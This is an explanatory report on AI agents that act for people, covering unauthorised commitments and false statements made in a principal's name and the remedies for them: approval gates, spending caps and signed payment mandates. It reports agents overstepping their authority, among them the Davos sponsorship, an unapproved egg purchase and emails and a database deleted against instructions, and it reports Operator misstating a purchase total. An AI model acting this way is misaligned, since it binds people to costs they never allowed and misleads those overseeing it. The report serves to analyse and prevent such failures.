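# Errors and unauthorised commitments by AI agents that act on a person's behalf

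## What it means for an AI agent to act for a person

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so besides writing text it can take actions such as sending a message, placing an order or deleting a file. People and companies now use agents to answer email, arrange meetings, shop and negotiate in their name. In an interview with Scientific American, one user of agents gave the example of a traveller who supplies a destination, a date and a credit card number, says "Go do it", and has the agent book the plane ticket. An agent acting for someone may misstate what that person thinks, knows or has done, or it may agree to something the person never allowed, and these two errors are easy to confuse.

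### The Davos sponsorship

In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small technology startup in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, an annual meeting of business leaders and policymakers in Davos, Switzerland. One evening he asked an agent to arrange it. According to a New York Times article that also ran as The Star's *AI agents* (2026), the agent worked while he slept. It searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them and tried to negotiate a speaking slot or, failing that, coffee with people he hoped to meet. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it got him the slot, but it also agreed, against his original instructions, to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000.

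Heyneman could not pay. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend.

CBS News' later report, *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, puts the fee at a round $30,000. In it, Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, the platform on which the agent ran, says that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. That is the vendor's account, and neither outlet printed Heyneman's prompt. The agent may have overridden a plain spending limit, or it may have had two requests that it could not satisfy together, such as getting him on stage and keeping the cost down. An ignored limit would call for enforcement, while a contradiction would call for the agent to check with Heyneman, but the organisers would have received the same acceptance in either case.

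### Statements and commitments

The principal is the person on whose behalf the agent acts, in this case Heyneman. The counterparty is the person or organisation that deals with the agent and may rely on what it says, here the businessman in Switzerland. Authority is what the principal has permitted the agent to do. A commitment is a statement or act that binds the principal or leads a counterparty to rely on it, such as an accepted offer, an order or a promise. By these definitions, the sponsorship was an unauthorised commitment, and would have been one even if the organisers had waived the fee.

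Most of this vocabulary comes from the law of agency, which developed around people such as brokers and company officers. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) notes an apparent consensus among lawyers that software cannot be an agent in the legal sense, but uses agency law to describe the problem, as this report does. Authority here means permission that the principal actually gave, although courts also recognise authority that a principal only appears to have given.

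Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Heyneman's agent said anything untrue about him or his company. It could have described both accurately and still accepted the fee. Accepting the fee arguably implied that Heyneman was willing to pay it, which was false. But that falsehood arose only because the agent made the commitment, and checking his biography would not have exposed it.

An agent can also fabricate a statement in a person's name without agreeing to anything. If the agent had told the organisers that Heyneman had addressed the forum before, for example, it would have made a claim in his name that rested on nothing he had said or supplied. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI evaluates AI systems, said in The Star's article that agents based on OpenClaw, a freely available agent program, can include completely made-up information in the reports they write. If such a report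 goes to a client under the user's name, the user has in effect asserted the made-up information.

Two real cases that Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), cite show how the failures come apart and how they combine. A shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Every detail it gave the shop could have been correct, and the trouble lay in the purchase. An airline's chatbot, on the other hand, authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. There a single message misdescribed the policy and gave the customer a price to rely on. (The principal in that case was a company, which changes nothing in the definitions.)

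An agent can exceed its authority even when what it says is true. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which the principal asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the principal's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The code is genuine, but the principal had only given the agent permission to read the forum.

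So a check for one failure can miss the other. For example, a careful fact-checker could have read the Davos acceptance without finding an error. To catch both failures, someone has to compare the message's statements with what the principal has said or supplied, and its commitments with what the principal has allowed.

### What changes when someone else receives the message

Chatbots made false statements long before they could send messages themselves. Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a scholar of business law, both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accept that text alone can do harm. But they argue that the passivity of such systems limits the harm, because a human user still has to interpret the output and act on it. Kolt makes the same point using online fraud as an example, noting that an agent can run a phishing campaign itself, whereas a chatbot can explain how to run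 one.

A person who reviews an agent's drafts before they are sent can catch errors about their own affairs that everybody else may miss. If the agent had shown Heyneman a draft accepting a fee of 24,000 francs, he would have known at once that he could not pay it. The businessman in Switzerland had only the messages to go on, and knew nothing about Heyneman's bank balance or his instructions to the agent.

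The counterparty may also act on what the message says. An organiser who thinks a sponsor has signed up can reserve a place, print a name or turn another sponsor away, and a retraction after that harms someone. By contrast, a user who spots a wrong answer on a screen can ignore it. Riedl and Desai criticise computer science for usually modelling only two parties, the agent and whoever sets its goal, whereas the law of agency has always had three. They argue that if principals could keep the bargains they liked and disown the rest, outsiders would stop dealing with agents altogether. The counterparty's interests therefore deserve consideration too, and the principal can't dismiss them by blaming the software.

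### How an agent works, and where an action can wait

The language model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program turns that text into action by running a cycle called the agent loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The program puts the user's request into a prompt, the set of textual instructions it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the program to do something, such as list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model makes no further tool calls and produces a message for the user, which may be an answer or a follow-up question.

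An agent's simplest form of memory is its prompt, which grows as the agent works. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, a guide to the company's Copilot command-line tool, the model receives the full conversation on every call, including all earlier tool calls and their results. Kolt also describes memory held in external databases, from which an agent can quickly retrieve what it needs for a task, and planning, in which the model breaks a large goal into smaller ones. In a design like GitHub's, an instruction that the principal typed at bedtime is still in the prompt hours later, but by then the prompt also contains everything that counterparties have written back.

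In the Davos case, the cycle would have run roughly like this. The instruction went into the prompt. The model requested a search, and the program ran it and returned names. The model then requested a message to one of those people, the program sent it, and a reply came back. Many rounds later, the model requested a message accepting the sponsorship, and the program sent that too. The program would have handled the acceptance much like the earlier request for coffee, since both used a messaging tool with a recipient and some text.

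A program can hold an action after the model requests it and before carrying it out. In *Agent loop*, its documentation for developers who build on Claude models, Anthropic tells them to use hooks, pieces of code that can intercept, modify or block a tool call before it runs. Developers can use hooks to build a review gate, which holds an action until a person or another program has checked it. Once the tool has run, the loop can only report the result. A user can restore a file from the Trash, but generally can't take back a text message sent to a stranger. The number of calls also matters when designing a gate. Anthropic says that a quick question may take two or three turns of the loop, while a complex task can chain together dozens of tool calls.

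An approval check on payments alone would probably have missed the Davos error because, according to the published account, the agent had promised money but not yet spent it. Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic about online commerce, where sellers' systems already require proof of identity and ability to pay, and a purchase above the buyer's credit limit fails. But they acknowledge that these checks can come too late when an agent negotiates or makes promises before the transaction reaches those systems, as Heyneman's agent did. A check on every outgoing message would have held the acceptance for approval, but it would also have held every invitation to coffee.

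### Ability and authority

Engineers have long limited what software can do through access control, which attaches a set of permissions to an account or a role. An account may be allowed to read a mailbox but not to delete from it, and the computer can apply that rule without judgement. Zhang and colleagues contrast these binary permissions with the way people instruct agents, in ordinary sentences whose meaning depends on context. In their example, a user named Emily asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. The deleted emails turn out to be promotions, and Emily loses nothing she wanted.

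Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure even though it did no harm. The agent could delete the emails but did not have permission to, and the result was harmless only by luck. The deletion was overreach, meaning any action outside the authority the principal has given, but it was not an unauthorised commitment because it did not commit Emily to anything. The same behaviour in a different inbox might delete a contract, even if a user who loses only junk mail may have little to complain about. Emily cannot know whether she has lost anything important until she checks, which is the work she had hoped to hand over.

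Even a simple instruction can leave the limits of an agent's authority unclear. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." An agent that moves an automatically created thumbnail to the Trash has interpreted this reasonably, since the user has 30 days to restore the file. The same instruction does not clearly authorise permanently deleting the thumbnail, even though the software can do that too. Pochampally also distinguishes between asking for information and asking for permission. If two files are named final_report.pdf, the agent needs to ask which one the user means. It also needs permission before permanently deleting either file, and it may need permission even when it has all the facts.

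People also disagree about what an instruction authorises. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios, choosing whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for information or refuse. All three agreed on 79. In twelve scenarios the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, such as a review of tomorrow's calendar when the proposed action was to move a meeting. In eight of those twelve, the majority still said that the agent should go ahead. Three students are a small panel, and another three might have been stricter, but their answers are some evidence against the idea that every instruction has one correct boundary that a good enough model would find.

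Human agents face the same difficulty and are legally expected to use good sense. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants a document to arrive by 10 a.m. and allows up to $100 for delivery. An agent who picks a $95 courier over a $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable lately has probably stayed within their authority, but an agent who spends $150 has exceeded it. The spending cap is exact, but it still leaves the agent plenty to decide. In Kolt's far less structured example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction does not specify the platform, the products, the customers or the acceptable ways of selling to them, so the agent must use discretion to do anything.

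Access control cannot remove that discretion without making the agent useless. Heyneman's agent needed to send messages, and without a messaging tool it could not have accepted a sponsorship or arranged a speech. But if the instruction is the only safeguard, nothing stops an agent that misreads it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents that hold business powers such as paying, approving and sending, therefore treats the agent's judgement about what it may do as a layer of defence that supplements technical enforcement but does not replace it.

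People disagree about how to prevent unauthorised commitments and false statements. Some want the principal to approve each commitment before it takes effect; Lee, whose company built Heyneman's agent, would let an agent draft any number of emails but send none without checking first. Others would set limits in advance, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted counterparties. A third group would give the agent wide discretion, with automated checks and correction afterwards. The choice depends on how accurately a model can represent one person, how often agents exceed their authority, whether people catch errors when an agent asks for approval, and who bears the loss when a commitment goes wrong.

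## The case for a person approving every commitment

Andrew Lee, whose company built Heyneman's agent, says in The Star's article that with an agent that drafts emails, "you prevent it from actually sending an email without checking with you first". People who share this view are happy for an agent to search, compare, draft and propose on its own, but they want sign-off for every commitment, meaning that the principal approves the specific action before it takes effect.

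Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected on broader grounds when Zoom's chief executive suggested that digital twins could attend meetings in people's place. A digital twin is a model given data about a person so that it can answer as that person would. In *Zoom CEO envisions AI deepfakes attending meetings in your place*, Willison (2024) called language models useful tools for thought but "terrible tools for delegating decision making to". Models were far weaker in June 2024, and his description of them as an "opaque random number generator" no longer fits well. His distinction between helping someone think and deciding for them holds up better, since people may want to keep a decision even when a model could make it competently.

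In *EqualAI CEO*, Miriam Vogel (2026), who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, asks of assistants that act in a person's name, "Who signed off?" One assistant, Instinct, sent an email for the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without consulting her. Another investor, Jason Yeh, only wanted to know which restaurants had free tables for dinner, but Instinct reserved one and he faced a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox should not become permission to send from it. Her column does not go as far as Lee's rule, however. She asks for safeguards that users know about before an assistant spends money or shares sensitive data, and for independent testers to confirm that assistants ask before acting.

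### Why the principal has to be the one who approves

Instructions leave out most of what a person would object to. Yeh presumably saw no need to add "and don't book anything" to a request for a list of free tables. People can't write down every limit beforehand, but they usually recognise a breach when they see one. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant whose agent had produced something far from what was wanted. Had it stopped earlier, the participant said, "maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were". A more capable model would guess those intentions better, but it still wouldn't know that the user fell out with the restaurant's owner last week unless someone told it.

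Sign-off also makes it easier to say who is responsible. If the principal saw and approved the recipient, the price and the wording, there is much less room to argue later about whether the agent had authority. Fortune (2026), reporting on a shopping collaboration between Visa and OpenAI, says banks and retailers worry about customers who say they never authorised a purchase. A log of the agent's actions does not settle that dispute. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, complains that Google's payment system for agents can trace the spending but doesn't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. Sign-off moves blame towards the principal, which is fair only if the approval request gave them a real chance to object.

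Some errors are also hard to undo. "A mistaken purchase may be refundable," Vogel writes. "An intimate disclosure cannot be taken back." Errors can stay hidden for a long time, too. Vogel cites a public record of 59 agent incidents, kept by the security firm Manifold, in which the median incident took 70 days to discover. Those incidents are not a sample of everyday errands, and a wrong dinner booking would be noticed sooner. But even within a day, the other party can do a lot in reliance on a promise.

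### From the agent's request to the principal's answer

A review gate needs a list of actions that trigger it. OpenAI's rules for developers whose agents operate a browser or desktop require the agent always to ask immediately before it sends or posts anything, or otherwise represents the user to a third party. It must do the same before confirming a payment, deleting data or subscribing to notifications. For some other actions, such as uploading a file or logging in to a site the user asked to visit, explicit permission in the original prompt can be enough. The user must do a few things personally, including the last step of changing a password.

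The program around the model then has to hold the action until a person reviews it. *Laravel AI SDK Ships a Human-in-the-Loop API* (Van Johnson, 2026) describes a simple version in Laravel, a toolkit for building web applications. A developer marks a tool, such as one that issues refunds, as requiring approval, and the model cannot change that setting. When the model requests a refund, the program pauses and sends the order number and the amount to a reviewer. The reviewer can approve the refund, refuse it with a reason that the agent will see, or approve a smaller sum, and the agent then continues.

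The content of an approval request matters as much as the pause for approval. OpenAI tells developers to explain the action, its risk and how the agent will apply the data or change. If the agent is about to share sensitive data, the request should also state what it will share, with whom and why. But a model that has misunderstood the task may write a misleading summary of it. Even an accurate request can be useless, as "Confirm your speaking slot at Davos?" would have been.

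*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a browser that produces the summary itself instead of relying on the model. The browser reads the recipient, the amount, the file and the destination site from the form it is about to submit. It shows these details on a card in its own interface, where the web page can't alter them, and tracks whether they came from the user's instruction or from the page. This works well for a bank transfer, which has a field for the amount. A text message has only a recipient and a message body, so in a case like Heyneman's the card would have to show the full wording of the acceptance, including the 24,000 francs.

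Approval must also apply to exactly what the person saw. A price can change between the tap and the purchase, or the agent can revise its draft. In Irshad and colleagues' design, the browser compares the action with the approved one again at the moment of dispatch. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, use a gateway, a separate program that the agent cannot reach:

1. The gateway stores the agent's tool call and draws the approval card from it.
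2. The user's phone signs a digest of the call, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the recipient, the amount or a word of the text.
3. The gateway carries out the stored call and nothing else.

Someone who approves a payment of 240 francs has not approved one of 24,000. In Pollishetty and Cargill's experiments, confirming on a phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the user's own computer. They also point out that approval cannot stop an action that the policy already allows, so if the list of triggers omits a type of commitment, the agent can make it without asking.

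If the person doesn't answer, the agent shouldn't act. Irshad and colleagues make refusal the default, so silence never counts as consent. OpenAI says that after a refusal the application must tell the model what did and did not run, since the model might otherwise continue as if the action had gone through. The counterparty can't give approval on the person's behalf either, because under OpenAI's rules emails, chats and web pages never grant permission by themselves. If approval had been required, the Davos acceptance would have waited until Heyneman woke up, and the slot might have gone to someone else by then. Supporters of sign-off accept such losses because they think people can usually live with a missed offer more easily than with a promise they can't keep.

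### Approving a plan, each action or only the commitment

Some products ask for approval at the start. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode in which Claude, working in the user's browser, first proposes a plan that names the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves, Claude works independently within the plan but still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. Reviewing a plan lets the user catch a misunderstanding before the agent wastes time on it. But the plan often can't include the terms of a commitment, because nobody knows them yet. Heyneman might have approved a plan to contact attendees and negotiate a slot, and the sponsorship fee would have come up hours later.

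Approving each action closes that gap but takes more effort from the user. In the side panel for Cowork, another of its agent products, Anthropic omits the plan, and in manual mode Claude asks before every action. One participant interviewed by Zhou and colleagues said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

In the third design, the agent asks for approval only at the end. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, worked this way. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces part of the standing instructions, in which OpenAI told the model to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. This reduces interruptions, but the user finds out about an early mistake only when the agent reaches the final step.

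Zhou and colleagues measured whether checking an agent's work partway through a task saves time. They had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, and repair its mistakes. In some trials participants checked only the finished work. In others they also checked at intermediate points, which the researchers had calculated by weighing the time spent on checks against the expected time spent redoing work. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Nearly all the gain came from early errors, where the checks saved about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% for errors in the middle of a task and made the task 4.5% longer for late errors.

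None of this committed the participants to anything, so the study provides evidence about wasted work but little about unauthorised promises. It does suggest that a check near the start and an approval step before the commitment serve different purposes and should be used together. Zhou and colleagues assumed agents that got each step right around nine times in ten, and such an agent completes ten steps without error only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). More reliable agents should need fewer checks between the first check and the final approval, but for high-stakes actions Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers consider mandatory checkpoints whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

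### Operator and the eggs

Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe. Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed email labels in bulk, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication and ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

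OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator draft a message and ask before sending it. When asked to email someone about a password reset, for example, Operator wrote the email and asked whether to send it. On certain sensitive sites, including email services, it also paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On a set of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. The 92% figure measures only whether the model asked, so the user would still have had to notice the wrong date on the medication reminder.

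In February 2025 Operator bought a dozen eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, without asking him first. This was the $31.43 purchase mentioned earlier, which Fowler described in a column that the NZ Herald reprinted. He had asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and had logged it in to grocery services that held his credit card details. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart, a delivery service, and bought a dozen for $13.19 while Fowler was away from his computer. Fees and a tip added $18.24. The AI Incident Database lists the case, *Incident 1028*, as an unauthorised transaction.

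Fowler learned of the unauthorised purchase from an alert on his phone. Operator also misreported the total as $19.68. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

The rule was sound, since Operator's instructions named purchases, but it relied on the model to apply it, and apparently there was no other check on the order. A gate like Laravel's avoids that weakness because the model doesn't decide whether approval is needed. Such a gate is harder to build for a browser agent, because its program receives a click at a screen position, while Laravel's receives a request to a refund tool. That is one reason to read the pending form directly, as Irshad and colleagues do.

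### What current agents require

OpenAI's later tests showed better results for high-stakes actions. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) covers an agent that combined Operator's browsing with other tools. The agent asked for approval before 100% of the tested financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Across all relevant actions it asked 91% of the time, about as often as Operator, although OpenAI says that limitations of the test made this an underestimate.

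OpenAI's current guidance no longer leaves the matter to the model. In its guide for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in 2026, OpenAI tells developers to keep users in control of purchases, data transmission and other actions that are hard to reverse, and to apply these controls in their own application as well as in the model's instructions. "The model's request to act is not user permission," it writes in the accompanying rules. If the model submits a batch of actions, the application should stop before the first one that needs approval. When the model writes code, the checks have to be inside the functions that the code calls, because a single script can perform many actions. Developers can still build applications with laxer controls, however.

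Anthropic is stricter than Lee about money and more relaxed about messages. It bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases in any mode, according to its permissions guide. But Anthropic says the side panel starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which Claude reviews its own actions for safety and pauses only when something needs the user's approval. Under this default, Claude may therefore send some messages without asking. Anthropic advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider switching to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

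### Asking only about what commits

Supporters of sign-off say that most of what an agent does needs no approval, in reply to the objection that an agent that keeps asking questions saves little time. In an earlier version of its guide *Computer use*, OpenAI says the safest default is to let the agent do all the safe work it can and then "pause exactly when the next action would create external risk". On a grocery errand, the agent can search, compare prices and fill the cart without interrupting anyone. Fowler would have had only one question to answer, at the checkout, and could have answered it in a second.

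OpenAI's rules also let developers group several imminent, well-defined actions into one confirmation, but not future steps that are still unclear. Heyneman could have used one tap before going to bed to approve ten texts proposing coffee. The sponsorship would have needed its own approval because its terms did not exist yet.

Negotiation is the hard case because almost any message to a stranger might commit the principal to something. OpenAI's list covers every message sent to a third party. A narrower requirement could cover only offers, acceptances and promises, but then something has to read each message and decide whether it is one of those. For example, "Sounds good, put us down for it" is an acceptance that names no sum. If the agent's own model decides, the requirement depends on the same judgement that allowed the egg purchase, which is why Lee's rule covers every email.

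## The case for limits set in advance

When Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without asking him, Instacart received a valid login and a stored card. If its checkout had also required proof that Fowler had authorised a purchase, the order would have failed. This protection against an agent's mistakes is the main attraction of a commitment limit, a bound on what an agent may agree to, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted counterparties or an expiry date. The principal sets the limit before the agent starts work, and ordinary software refuses anything outside it.

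A model may ignore an instruction, and a person approving the fortieth request of the day may not read it. A program that enforces a $100 cap rejects a $120 payment every time, even while the principal is asleep.

Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which let people sign in without a password. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that agents already transact faster than a person could supervise them. He wants every agent to have a verifiable identity and every transaction to fall within limits set by a human, who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time. The alliance writes standards of this kind, so he has an interest in their adoption. But many consumers are also wary of letting agents spend their money. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in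 Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorise payments.

### Why an instruction isn't a limit

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) consider a traveller who puts a credit card number and a budget in an agent's prompt. The budget holds only if the model follows it, and an attacker might get the model to reveal the card number. They would prefer the booking service to store the card and enforce the spending limit itself.

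Agents have broken instructions much plainer than a budget. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenClaw agent that deleted a researcher's emails after being told not to, and a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although its standing instructions prohibited destructive operations. Newer models may do this less often, but with a fixed limit the principal doesn't need to know how often agents break instructions.

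Strangers who deal with an agent can plant text that its model mistakes for an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent this. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore tells developers to treat every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. The agent may still choose a poor product, but limits set in advance restrict how much harm it can do.

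### Caps, lists and dates

A limit on each purchase does not limit the total. An agent that restocks household supplies with only a $100 limit per purchase could make ten purchases of $90 and spend $900 of the user's money without breaking a rule.

Adding a total cap of $300 makes the software refuse the fourth purchase, which would raise the total from $270 to $360. If the cap per purchase is *c*, the agent may make at most *n* purchases and the total cap is *B*, the most it can spend is the smaller of *n* × *c* and *B*. With a cap of $100 per purchase, a limit of ten purchases and a total cap of $300, that is $300. With only the cap per purchase, the agent can keep spending until it reaches the card's balance or credit limit.

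The total cap is also much harder to enforce. Checking one purchase means comparing two numbers, but checking a total requires somebody to keep a running sum across every shop the agent uses. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who allows $300 a month for groceries. The shop whose order takes the total over the limit sees a valid card and has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has drafted a framework for a shared record of what the consumer authorised. Companies involved in a payment could consult and update it before, during and after the transaction.

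A list of permitted counterparties keeps the agent from paying a fraudster, but also from using a cheaper shop that the user had never heard of. An expiry date stops an old permission from being used for something new, though it conflicts with some of the errands people most want to hand over. One of AP2's examples is "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100", which could take an hour or six months.

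### Stating who delegated what to which agent

A shop can apply these limits only if it knows that it is dealing with an agent. If the user shares a password with the agent, the shop can't tell the agent from the user. South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which would let the shop verify that an AI agent is making the request, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the specific action.

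An agent can prove its permissions to a shop with a credential, a signed digital record that identifies the agent and the person it acts for and lists what the agent may do. The signature lets the shop detect any later change to the record. South and colleagues build the credential on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols that websites already use to give an application access to somebody's calendar or to confirm who is signing in. A shop could let an agent browse but refuse its attempt to buy if its credential permits only browsing. A user could also issue separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service can refuse an agent that tries to fill in a personal form with information from work documents.

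The credential also helps when both sides use agents. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a hospital's agent submits a patient's claim to an insurer's agent. Without a way to check identities, a third agent could pose as the hospital and submit false claims. But a valid signature does not show that the person understood what they signed, so the wording of the permission still matters.

### A purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

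Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance confirmed that Google had donated the protocol to it, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has allowed. The shop receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate covering the money. A mandate is open while it contains only limits and closed once it names a particular purchase.

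The documentation includes sample records for a pair of gold trainers, women's size 9, which cost $199. The user has set a maximum of $200 and will not be present when the agent buys them. The purchase works as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of these trainers from one named shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200 to the same shop and refers to the checkout mandate, so nobody can use it for an unrelated order.
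2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a model, shows the user both mandates. The user confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface has them signed with a key that the agent cannot reach. Each mandate also names the agent's own key, so no other agent can use it. The user can now leave.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout that states the goods and the price.
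4. The agent writes closed versions of both mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the closed payment mandate with the user's limits. If the price had risen to $205, the purchase would end here. At $199, the provider releases a payment token.
6. The shop checks that the checkout is the one it signed and that the order meets the user's conditions. It then starts the payment.
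7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

All the checks must run in ordinary code, even at a shop that uses an AI agent to talk to customers. If a mandate contains a condition that the shop's software doesn't recognise, the check fails. The shop can also send the agent back to get the user's approval for the finished order, in which case the purchase becomes an ordinary sign-off. Because the price limit is in the payment mandate, a shop that doesn't process its own payments doesn't have to learn that the customer would have paid up to $200.

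Limits set in advance can themselves be wrong. The agent drafts the mandates, and the specification does not cover how it turns the user's request into limits. If it writes size 9 for a user who asked for size 8, the user has to notice the error on the confirmation screen. Users who write the rules themselves can also get them wrong, which researchers have studied in experiments. Software will enforce a mistaken limit as strictly as a correct one. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50. A developer who reads that as dollars could set a cap a hundred times too low.

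AP2 relies partly on the agent to prevent a mandate from being used twice. An agent must not reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. Wallets, card networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. For repeated purchases, the user can choose to limit how often the agent may pay, set a total budget, or do both. Ten $90 purchases would therefore be allowed if the user had signed a mandate with a $100 maximum per purchase, unlimited repeat use and no budget.

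### Connecting a charge to the task

In an example from Luitel, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the payment service's show a charge, and the agent company's show the instruction not to buy. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The user may have given the agent access to the shop weeks earlier. That access still permits a purchase, and the instruction not to buy never leaves the agent company's system.

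In Luitel's remedy, the agent company keeps the original wording of that instruction and turns it into limits that other companies can check. Here the limits are to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and give no other agent the power to buy. The user approves them, and the company signs a record linking them to the account and the agent. A task reference, which is a random identifier used for one job only, then accompanies every request and appears in every company's records. At checkout the retailer looks up the signed record, finds that it prohibits buying and stops the order. Each company keeps its records in a form that makes later changes detectable, and the user gets a receipt showing that the agent attempted a purchase and the shop blocked it.

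AP2 provides part of this. A shop that required a checkout mandate would have refused the shirt order, because the user never signed one. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts could show what the user approved and what each company saw. But a shop that accepts a stored card without a mandate is in the same position as Instacart was with the eggs.

An old mandate could also cause trouble. Last week, the user might have asked the same agent to *buy* a shirt for under $30, and the agent might never have found one. If that mandate is still valid, the agent could use it today, and the purchase would pass every signature and limit check. The protocol leaves the choice of mandate to the agent. It recommends the shortest workable expiry, and the mandates for the gold trainers last one hour. Luitel's task reference would catch the mismatch even without an expiry date, if the agent company's software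 attaches the reference and the model can't swap it for another.

Other efforts address parts of the same problem. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes Verifiable Intent, a framework announced in March 2026 that links the consumer's identity, instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. The US standards agency NIST is working on agent identity, but proposes to begin with agents inside organisations, where a single body controls most of the systems.

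AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep the records or how anyone retrieves them for a dispute. It also does not determine who bears the loss, which is largely a question of law.

### Davos with a payment cap

Suppose Heyneman had given his agent a week-long mandate before going to bed, allowing it to pay up to 500 francs in total, and only to the event's organisers. The agent would still have negotiated and sent its acceptance. No money moves at that point, so there would have been no checkout and no payment mandate to compare with the limit.

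If the agent later tried to pay, the wallet would block the payment. Heyneman's money would be safe, but the organisers would still have an acceptance in his name. His lack of money already limited what the agent could pay, and that didn't keep him out of trouble with the organisers.

Payments are easier to limit than promises because they have to pass through a company that can refuse them, whereas a promise can be made in any wording, by text message, email or phone.

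### What could limit a promise

One option is to let the agent send only messages approved in advance. Heyneman could have approved a few, with blanks for names and dates only: an introduction, an invitation to coffee, a request for terms, and a note saying that he would answer any offer himself. Without a template for accepting offers, the agent could not have accepted one directly. Even so, a template such as "Yes, that works for us" could accept a fee if it answered a message that proposed both a time and a fee. Templates also rule out real negotiation, which is how Heyneman's agent got him the slot, so they are better suited to simple tasks such as booking haircuts.

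Another option is to tell the counterparty what the agent can't do. South and colleagues criticise existing limits as one-sided, because a service dealing with an agent usually can't see what the user has prohibited. The messaging program could add a line to everything Heyneman's agent sent: "This assistant can discuss terms but cannot accept them. Only Sebastian Heyneman can." The program would have to add it, rather than the agent, because a model that overlooks a spending limit might also leave out the notice.

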